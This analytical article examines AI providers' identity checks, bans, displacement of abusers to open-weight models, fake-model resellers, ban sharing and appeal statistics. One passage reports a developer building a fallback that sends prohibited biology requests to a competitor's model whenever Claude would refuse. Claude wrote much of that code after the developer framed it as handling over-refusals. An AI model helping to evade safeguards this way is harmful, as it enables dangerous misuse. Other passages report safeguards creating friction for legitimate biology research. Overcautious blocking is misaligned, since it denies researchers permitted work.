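Verified accounts are especially valuable to thieves because a stolen login comes with the owner's permissions. Anthropic therefore makes Defense Access members replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop allowing long-lived keys in that tier. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to one week at most, unless they had also stolen the replacement key.

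Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Losing a tier is much milder than a ban, because the member can still use the generally available models. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose the special access until it is back under the limit. Refused applicants can apply again after seven days. Approved users whose work still gets blocked can report a false positive through a form, and staff review the specific block, according to an email Anthropic (2026) sent to an applicant.

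New evidence won't help every applicant. In an earlier version of the programme page, from October, Anthropic's listed reasons for refusal included an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are reasonable, but even a careful security firm can do little about the laws of the country it operates in.

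OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity verification and later added tiers for people who provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must pass a government ID check and log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is harder to steal than a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the passkey deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing members until 1 October. Members who missed the deadline returned to standard access and could still use ChatGPT.

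When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI also considers their ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. This probably favours established experts over beginners who want the same tools to learn the profession.

### Biologists have fewer options

OpenAI offers its biology tier only to organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show that the research fits the institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The approved uses are broad and include vaccine development, diagnostics, data analysis and supervised teaching. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, for organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models.

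The contract favours OpenAI. The customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI may suspend or end the customer's access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business, and the suspension clause doesn't require notice or reasons.

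Researchers without such access have to work with stricter filters. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes an earlier scheme for selected institutions, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for beneficial research.

In the summer of 2026, most biologists had no way to get full access to Anthropic's best models. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, so Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government.

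Until such a programme is open to everyone who qualifies, a restriction aimed at very few people hinders ordinary biologists. The restriction also leaves a lot of help available, since Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application.

### The dispute over Russian passports

Identity checks have also led to complaints about nationality. On 29 October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that Russian passport holders had lost their accounts immediately after showing their passports. One is a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban.

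Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans. One published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, which said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed them. The letter didn't name the rule he had broken. Another said that his appeal had failed and that he could only export his chats.

Anthropic has confirmed only that it checks some users' identities through Persona and that it may ban an account after verification. It hadn't commented on these complaints when Meduza published them. A day later, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans, and noted that nobody had authenticated the letter.

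Anthropic's published policy lists the countries and regions where people may use Claude and doesn't mention citizenship. If Anthropic bans New Zealand residents for holding Russian passports, it is enforcing a rule they had no way of knowing about.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic treated the passport as evidence of where the user lives. This would fit Meduza's reports of bans on people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. Many people live outside the country that issued their passport, so a passport is poor evidence of where they live.

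The accounts may also have looked suspicious before the check, which could be why Anthropic asked for a document. In early October, users inside Russia reported a separate wave of bans, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One of them had paid $200 a month for over a year and connected through a server in Helsinki. Users in Hong Kong, another unsupported territory, reported bans after connecting through VPNs. A Russian emigrant who uses a VPN or visits family in Russia could produce some of the same signals.

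Meduza also found that some users with Chinese passports had passed verification, although Anthropic doesn't support China either. This makes a general ban on citizens of unsupported countries unlikely, but Anthropic could still treat Russians differently. The complaints can't show how often Anthropic bans Russians, because those who pass the check have little reason to post about it.

Anthropic could settle most of this by stating whether it considers citizenship. It could also publish the ban rates for Russian passport holders and for everyone else, among users it asked to verify for the same reason. Accepting proof of residence, such as a visa, would help the users more. The man in New Zealand could then prove where he lives, which is the only criterion in the published rule.

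### Privacy, exclusion and fraud

Even when a check works as intended, users give up some privacy. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. If a face scan leaks, people can't change their face as they would a password. Verification also attaches a legal name to conversations that may cover illness, politics or legal trouble. This is a smaller change for subscribers, who have usually already given their payment details, than for free users.

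The document rules exclude anyone whose only ID is expired, damaged, digital or a temporary paper document. Refugees may be unable to ask their own government for a new passport without endangering themselves or their families. Providers could let a university or employer vouch for such people, and would often learn more about their work that way than from a passport.

Dishonest users can borrow, buy, steal or forge an identity. The operator of the covert research platform returned with consumer subscriptions under new identities, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it had asked for documents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and finds that the available ones work only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. A state-backed group is therefore much less likely to fail a check than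 an ordinary scammer.

Identity checks are also harder to apply to users of AI models than to large buyers of computing power. Ansari notes that a cloud company can identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, whereas requests to a model are small, numerous and often written by software. Verifying a shop owner doesn't identify the customers who email her AI agent, and a reseller with one verified account can still pass on requests from hundreds of strangers.

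Verification holds people accountable more effectively when they have something to lose. A security firm that misuses Red Team Access risks losing its tier and damaging its reputation, and the provider knows whom to contact if an agent attacks the wrong company. This accountability is a good reason to ask for documents before unlocking attack tools, but a much weaker reason to ask everyone who wants help with a letter. A universal check would exclude many harmless people, and the most capable abusers could still get through.

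Mistakes also become more serious when a ban is tied to a person's identity. A wrongly banned user can often start again with another email address, even if the terms forbid it, but not if their passport and face are on a list of banned people. A victim of identity theft could end up on the list without ever having used the service. Before a provider adds anyone to such a list, a person should review the evidence. If the provider reverses the ban, it should delete the entry and make sure that its verification company does the same.

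## Whether blocked users move to other models

An abuser who loses an account or fails an identity check can switch to a competitor or run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use, so no provider can cut them off. Continuing blocked activity on another model is usually called displacement. If every abuser did this and lost nothing by switching, bans would prevent almost no harm but would still disrupt the work of people banned by mistake.

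### The net effect of a ban

The net effect of enforcement is the share of harm it really prevents. Let *s* be the share of the blocked activity that continues by any route, whether on a new account, with another model or without AI. Let *q* be how effective this activity then is compared with before. The net effect is

1 − *s* × *q*

Suppose a provider bans several phishing gangs that used to steal 1,000 passwords a day. Suppose also that 70% of their activity continues on other models, where it is 60% as effective. The gangs would then steal 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 420 passwords a day, so the bans would have prevented 58% of the thefts.

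A better open-weight model raises *q*. If the gangs switch to one that makes them 80% as effective as before the ban, they steal 560 passwords and the net effect falls to 44%, although the provider hasn't changed anything. Some gang members who had given up may also return to use the better model. If that raises *s* to 0.8, the net effect falls to 36%.

*q* can exceed 1, because a gang whose old model refused half its requests may do better with a weaker model that refuses nothing. With *s* = 0.9 and *q* = 1.2, the gangs would steal 1,080 passwords a day, 8% more than before the ban.

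A single average for all banned users can also be misleading, because those who do the most harm are probably the most likely to continue. The next table splits banned users into two groups, again with invented numbers.

| | Casual abusers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of banned users | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the harm before the ban | 50% | 50% |
| *s* | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| *q* | 0.5 | 0.9 |
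| Net effect | 90% | 14.5% |

The net effect is 82% if the provider weights the two groups by number of users, but 52% if it weights them by harm, which is what matters.

The same arithmetic applies to the shop owner if the provider bans her by mistake. If she can move 70% of her agent's work to another model and it does that work 60% as well, she loses 58% of the agent's value. Bans that are harder to get around therefore stop more abuse but also harm wrongly banned users more. An honest user may lose more than an abuser, because she won't buy stolen keys or lie about her identity, and she probably hasn't prepared a replacement.

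### Using several models is not the same as moving

Providers' threat reports describe many actors who used more than one model. Most of them used each model for what it did well and weren't reacting to a ban. In Anthropic's September report, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, including at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude couldn't make images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the operator of a pro-Russian campaign in Africa asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for attacking air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network.

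Using several models still makes bans less effective. A user banned from one already has accounts and a harness set up for the others, and can move the work the same day.

Other actors changed models because a model refused their requests. The developer of the covert platform for life scientists built a fallback that sent a request to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse it. Later the developer added an automatic test that failed if a prohibited biology request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Zhipu's researchers gave up on distilling Claude Fable's hacking skills and switched partly to Claude Opus 4.6. A provider that protects only its newest model can therefore shift misuse to its older ones.

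OpenAI reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any model replaced ChatGPT in the planning. The campaign hardly reached anyone. No video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views a month after it started.

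There is less evidence that bans cause users to move to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 came from an actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing ChatGPT, but Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) treats the overlap as a sign that the actor was using both. A Russian operation called "Stop News" resumed on ChatGPT after OpenAI banned it in 2024. It also looked for other companies' tools to make videos, but it may have wanted those tools even without the ban.

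None of these reports gives the date the actor first used the second model. Two providers could find out by comparing records. If most of the actors they have in common opened the second account in the weeks after the first provider's ban, the ban probably caused the move. If the second account usually predates the ban, the actors were already using both models.

The quality of the model also matters less for some kinds of misuse than for others. A user linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar had ChatGPT write a batch of seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The number of followers apparently mattered much more than the text, so switching to a weaker model would have made little difference to Rybar. For propaganda of this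 kind, *q* is probably close to 1 already.

### How far behind open-weight models are

For harder tasks, *q* depends on how good the alternatives are. Several organisations measure this as a delay, the time since the best closed models (those available only through a provider) reached the level of today's best open-weight ones. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and related analyses, and from two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

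| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average of leading models | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, from single tasks to long attacks, by GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
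| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement over general ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are better evidence of what a model can do with a new task.

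The delay also seems to be longer for agents. On AISI's single hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In exercises that require a whole attack on a simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI results in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of these exercises. Clark suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the results of the longer exercises support his view.

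Open-weight models may be catching up with closed models at hacking. UK AISI had found earlier open-weight models to be 6 to 10 months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was still significantly weaker than the newest closed models. But the security company Irregular found that it kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed attempts much more reliably than GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, every model tested scored zero on one of Irregular's hardest sets of tasks. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

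How much ability a banned user loses because of a six-month delay depends on the task. They lose almost none for writing phishing emails, which models could do well years ago. For an attack that only this autumn's closed models can complete, *q* may be near zero until an open-weight model catches up, and then rise quickly. Bans therefore mainly delay the most advanced misuse, which can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair the weaknesses that the closed models have found.

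These comparisons probably exaggerate what an abuser loses by switching models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards for the tests, while the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal therefore has to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that rarely does.

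Running the best open-weight models also takes money and skill. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at only half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent access from a company that hosts the model, and that company can ban them too. But they can then try another host or use a smaller model that runs on a single computer.

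### Why a licence can't replace a ban

Many developers of open-weight models forbid harmful uses in their documentation, but this does little to stop someone who has the files. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 106 referred to a usage policy in their documentation. About 61% came with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change and pass on the model.

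An open-source licence can contradict the developer's own usage policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict the purposes they can be used for. Neither the licence nor the documentation mentions the policy, so a user could argue that they never agreed to it. American courts have often refused to enforce terms that people could only have found by following a link. Even a licence that does restrict use may be hard to enforce, because it relies on copyright and courts haven't settled whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

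Better drafting could solve some of these legal problems, but the developer would still struggle to enforce the licence. When the shop's agent uses a downloaded copy, the developer sees no requests, has no account to suspend and can't recall the file. Users can also remove the guardrails from their copy, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The developer could sue someone who breaks the licence, but only after learning who they are and what they did. That may deter a company with a reputation and assets, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal.

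A provider can do little about a tool that no longer depends on its models. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses models running on local machines to write its reports on individuals. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work, but acknowledges that the ban doesn't affect the platform.

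### What happened after bans elsewhere

Nobody has measured *s* and *q* for banned users of AI models. The closest evidence comes from social media and from police action against online crime, where researchers have tracked what people did after losing a service.

The best-known success is Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful communities, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments and compared the communities' members with similar users. More members left Reddit than expected. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the communities they moved to didn't become more hateful. But the study covered only Reddit, so it can't show what those who left did on other sites.

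*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites than on Reddit, but the former r/The_Donald users showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. In the formula, *s* fell, but *q* may have risen for those who remained.

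When Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, its users apparently replaced all their activity there with activity on other fringe networks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared active Parler users with a control group, using panels that recorded about 112,700 Americans' visits to many sites. Losing Parler made its users more likely to visit other fringe networks on a given day, by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, didn't fall. The evidence is especially strong because the panels covered the sites people moved to as well as Parler.

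In the same month, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied a panel of more than 500,000 users. Misinformation declined among the removed users and their followers, who no longer had those posts to share. The removals came right after the attack on the US Capitol, which also changed people's behaviour, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the decline the removals caused. Like the first Reddit study, this one didn't measure what people did on other platforms.

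Attack-for-hire services, known as booters, are a closer comparison. A booter lets customers who can't hack knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, for a few tens of dollars a month. Researchers can count the attacks worldwide, whichever service carries them out, so the total still includes attacks by customers who switch services.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined five years of such data. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. After the FBI coordinated an operation against many booters in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Police in several countries began a larger campaign in December 2022. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), its first wave reduced attacks by 20 to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites came back,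 typically within a day. A second wave had little effect on the number of attacks.

The net effect on the closed services' customers is the percentage drop in all attacks divided by the share of attacks those services had carried out. If the booters closed in 2018 had carried out half of all attacks, a drop of a third would mean that two thirds of their activity stopped, but if they had carried out nearly all attacks, only about a third of it stopped. AI providers would need to make the same correction, because a ban can greatly reduce the banned users' activity and barely change total misuse if those users were responsible for only a small part of it.

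Skill and convenience also affect whether blocked users move to another AI model. Many customers of booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, depended on a simple website, and the sites that returned under new addresses had 80 to 90% fewer visitors. A scammer who can only use a chat app may likewise give up, or take weeks to find a replacement. More skilled actors can switch their software to another model by changing a few settings. Bans should therefore work best against beginners, but they will become less effective against them as open-weight models get easier to use.

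Someone banned from Twitter loses followers who may never join the next site, but someone banned from Claude can still reach the same readers or victims, who were never on Claude. A propagandist, for example, keeps the same X accounts and only needs another source of text. The studies of Reddit and Twitter are therefore likely to overstate what a provider can achieve with a ban. The Parler study is more relevant because Parler's users moved to similar sites that were ready to receive them, much as a banned user can move to another model.

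### Honest users and falsely labelled models

Honest users also have to move when a provider bans them by mistake or doesn't serve their country. Another official provider is usually the best choice if one will accept them. But some people need a particular model, for example to study it, and turn to a reseller, which may not provide what they paid for.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where it comes from. Code linked to 187 academic papers used these services, and 116 of the papers had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The researchers then tested 24 models offered by three popular services, comparing their answers to carefully chosen questions with the typical answers of known models. Eleven failed this check, and another three differed substantially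 from the official versions.

Resold models could perform much worse than the official versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions in a medical test correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. In safety tests, some resold models gave less harmful answers than the official ones, while others scored almost twice as high for harmfulness. A safety researcher who tested a model through a reseller could therefore publish conclusions about its safety that don't hold for the official version.

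A fingerprint match suggests that a reseller has swapped the model but doesn't prove it, and technical problems can also make answers worse. Zhang and colleagues don't extend their results to the other 14 services. Their figures are still alarming for anyone whose agent handles money. If the shop owner tested her refund agent on the official model and then moved it to a reseller, a different model might be deciding who gets a refund. She might also have nobody to complain to, since individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services and four had closed by the time of writing.

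Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access but sent its customers' requests to another model and installed software that stole their login details. The group sold stolen Claude logins to other resellers, so accounts taken from honest people trying to get around a block entered the same market that serves abusers. Some resellers also record their customers' conversations and sell them to companies that train models.

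Mislabelling also happens in the other direction. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly served Claude to some of their customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days, and DeepSeek's practice affected some users of coding harnesses, including OpenCode. An OpenCode user who switched to DeepSeek after Anthropic's January block may therefore have been using Claude again without knowing it, while a third company received their code. The relayed requests contained passwords and internal documents from several organisations.

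### Sharing intelligence between providers

Providers can make it harder for blocked users to move to other models by telling each other about the actors they find. After OpenAI reported that a previously banned actor was active again on its platform, Anthropic investigated and found a Kenyan operation that used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Anthropic also told other AI companies how the dating-app network had used their models. OpenAI says that information it and Meta shared about scammers led to further investigations.

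If sharing reduced *s* in the phishing example from 0.7 to 0.4, the net effect would rise from 58% to 76%. Sharing can't stop anyone from running an open-weight model on their own hardware, so it helps most against misuse for which only closed models work well. It also does little about companies that don't take part. It wouldn't have done much in the Kenyan case, since the tweets apparently reached no real audience.

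If providers copy each other's bans, one provider's mistake can lock an innocent user out of all of them. Suppose four providers each wrongly ban one in 1,000 honest customers a year, and someone has an account with each. If every provider copies the others' bans, that person's risk of losing all four accounts in a year is about 4 in 1,000. If the providers decide separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the risk is one in a trillion. Real mistakes are related, because different classifiers may misclassify the same harmless script as malware. But if providers decided separately, most wrongly banned people would still be able to use another provider.

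Copied bans can also make weak evidence look strong. If one provider bans the shop owner on a hunch and a second bans her because the first did, a reviewer at a third may conclude that two companies have independently found her dangerous. Even the first provider might take the second ban as confirmation and reject her appeal.

Providers can avoid much of this by sharing evidence instead of verdicts. A recipient can check its own records for a malicious web domain, a piece of malware or activity that fits the description of a scam, but it can do little with a blacklisted name or email address except copy the decision. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic did its own investigation before removing the account. That is a sensible minimum except when an attack is under way, and even then the recipient could suspend the account temporarily while it checks. Each shared entry should show which provider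 made it and on what grounds, and expire unless someone renews it. A provider that reverses a ban should tell every company that received the original report, since the user often won't know which companies did.

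## Wrongful bans and appeals at AI companies

Reversals on appeal are an obvious place to look for wrongful bans, because a provider that lifts a ban is usually admitting a mistake. Anthropic first reported its bans, appeals and reversals for the second half of 2024 and has updated the figures every six months. The overturn rate in the table is the share of appeals that end with the restriction lifted.

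| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Reversals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37 |

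Anthropic's ban figures may not be consistent over time. For the first half of 2025, it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. Six months later, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and regional rules. This change came before bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026, so it can't explain that rise.

Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, so Anthropic probably banned many more real people than before. If the extra ten million bans had all hit fake accounts whose operators never appeal, appeals would have stayed near 52,000. Fraudsters may have started to appeal in bulk, since AI can write the appeals for them, but unless they fooled the reviewers, that should have lowered the overturn rate, which instead tripled. Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day, compared with 9 a day in the previous half-year.

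A higher overturn rate can also be a good sign, because reviewers may have become more careful. Or more of the bans may be for reasons that are easier to disprove. For example, a user can send a lease to show that they don't live in an unsupported country, but it's harder to find evidence that they weren't planning a fraud. A single error that affects many users could also raise the rate. In January Anthropic said it was reversing accidental bans of people who had used third-party harnesses, though it's unclear whether it counted these as successful appeals. Some reversals are probably of bans from the previous half-year, since Anthropic currently warns banned users of delays.

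### Why neither ratio is the error rate

For users, the most important figure is the share of bans that are wrong. People call this the false positive rate, but they also use that name for the share of innocent accounts that a detector flags, which is usually much smaller. The table could be misread as showing that 10.6% or 0.37% of bans are wrong.

The 10.6% covers only people who appealed. Innocent users are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so mistakes should be more common in this group than among all bans. The 0.37% is probably too low, because it counts everyone who didn't appeal as guilty. Nobody appealed more than 96% of the bans. Some of these accounts were fake, but others may have belonged to people who missed the email, gave up or opened another account.

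A provider can also discourage appeals. OpenAI warns in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that misusing the complaints process, for instance with "manifestly unfounded notices", may lead to action. This is a reasonable defence against spam, but users who don't know what they are accused of can't easily tell whether an appeal would look unfounded.

Fake accounts lower the share of bans that are reversed, so the overall figure understates the rate for real people. If, for example, 10 million of the 11.4 million bans hit fake accounts and nobody appealed them, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million bans. Anthropic could clear this up by breaking down its bans by cause. It already breaks down its child-safety reports, on the same page, by how it found the material.

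Reviewers also make mistakes. If they repeat the classifier's error, the rejected appeal will seem to confirm the ban. They may also believe an abuser with a convincing story, or lift a justified ban to give someone a second chance. Leaving aside justified bans that were lifted, 42,000 is the minimum number of wrongful bans. None of the published figures gives a useful maximum.

### Two providers with the same totals

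The next table shows two hypothetical providers, one careful and one careless. Both would report the same totals that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

| | Careful provider | Careless provider |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned users | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Of these, how many appeal | 50,000 (50%) | 200,000 (10%) |
| Of these appeals, how many succeed | 40,000 (80%) | 40,000 (20%) |
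| Rightly banned users | 11,300,000 | 9,400,000 |
| Of these, how many appeal | 348,000 (3.1%) | 198,000 (2.1%) |
| Of these appeals, how many succeed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **All appeals** | **398,000** | **398,000** |
| **All reversals** | **42,000** | **42,000** |
| Share of bans that are wrong | 0.9% | 17.5% |
| Innocent users who stay banned | 60,000 | 1,960,000 |

The careless provider bans 20 times as many innocent people. Few of these bans are overturned, because most of the people banned have free accounts and don't bother to appeal, and because the provider's reviewers usually defer to the first decision. This scenario is probably too pessimistic for Anthropic, but it is consistent with the published totals.

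The overturn rate can even fall because a provider gets worse at handling appeals. If the careful provider's reviewers rejected every appeal, its overturn rate would drop to zero, but it would still ban 100,000 innocent people and would reinstate none of them. A company that aimed for a low overturn rate could reach it this way.

An audit of randomly chosen bans would distinguish the two providers. The provider would draw 2,000 bans from the whole half-year, including those nobody appealed. It would give them to experienced reviewers who hadn't made the original decisions and didn't know whether the user had appealed. It should mix in some accounts it never banned, so that the reviewers can't assume every user is guilty. The reviewers should also ask users for an explanation where a real person might answer.

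Such an audit would find about 18 wrongful bans at the careful provider (range 9 to 26) and about 350 at the careless one (range 318 to 384). Chance would rarely push the counts outside these ranges. If each case took half an hour, one person could finish the audit in about six months, which is very little work for a company that bans 63,000 accounts a day.

If most banned accounts are fake, a simple random sample of bans would include few real people. The provider should sample each cause separately, for example 2,000 bans for fake sign-ups, 2,000 for regional rules and 2,000 for harmful use, and weight the results by each cause's share of all bans. Reviewers won't be able to decide every case, but they can count the unclear ones separately and give the error rate as a range. Outside auditors would be more credible than the provider's own staff, but they would have to read private conversations,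 so it might be better if they checked only part of the sample.

### Finding out about the ban

Suppose a shop owner's AI agent stops working one morning because the provider has banned her. If the provider is Anthropic, she can fill out an appeal form, but only while logged in to the banned account. This may shut out people who have lost access to the email address they signed up with.

OpenAI normally sends an email, but it says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons. A user in *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025) posted the message he received that December, which mentioned activity "not permitted under our policies" without naming the activity or the policy. The verification page had just crashed when he tried to verify his identity, so he assumed the ban was a technical error. The email gave him no way to check whether he was right.

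Users whose whole Google Account is disabled get an explanation when they try to sign in, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company notifies users of confirmed violations in the product or by email, and that repeated violations may lead to restrictions.

Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a series of steps for developers who use Gemini models through an API key. Google may first email them to understand what they are doing and help them comply, then limit or pause their access. It closes accounts only as a last resort and for serious violations. This is close to what the shop owner would need, since she could explain her refund emails before losing anything. But Google says only that it *may* take these steps, and the people it suspended over OpenClaw in February reported no such contact.

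### Writing the appeal and waiting for an answer

The shop owner may not know what she is accused of, but she has to answer the accusation to appeal. When a project on Google Cloud, Google's hosting service, is suspended, Google asks the customer what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and what they have done to fix it. These questions suit cases of stolen keys, and ErikaB (2026) writes in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* that suspected key misuse or account hijacking is often the reason for a suspension. But a customer who did nothing wrong and has found no intruder will find the questions hard to answer.

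ErikaB, a community manager at Google, advises customers to include all relevant information in their first appeal, because missing information can cause long delays. A second appeal in the same case can send the customer back to the end of the queue. A customer who guesses wrong about the cause of the restriction and later finds the right one has to choose between leaving a bad appeal in place and risking a longer wait.

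Appeals don't always reach an independent reviewer, since Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews appeals against its own bans. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI stated that a human agent reviews appeals against terminated accounts. More recently, OpenAI wrote that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", though elsewhere it promises to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds. For some violations, a Google reviewer evaluates a second appeal with any new information, and Google closes all later appeals without reviewing them.

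OpenAI aims to complete appeals within 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer, according to its *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026). The company says it will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share. ErikaB acknowledges waits of up to three weeks at Google Cloud. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a developer reported that Google promised an answer within two business days but had not replied after two weeks. Anthropic gives banned users no target time for appeals, although it aims to decide applications for its lowest cybersecurity tier in two days.

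A two-week wait for an appeal decision matters much more to a shop that relies on an agent to handle refunds than to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes. Long before the decision arrives, the shop's owner will have moved the agent to another provider or gone back to answering emails herself. A provider could therefore first review appeals from accounts with running agents and a long harmless history, though this would also get some abusers a faster answer.

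### Money and data

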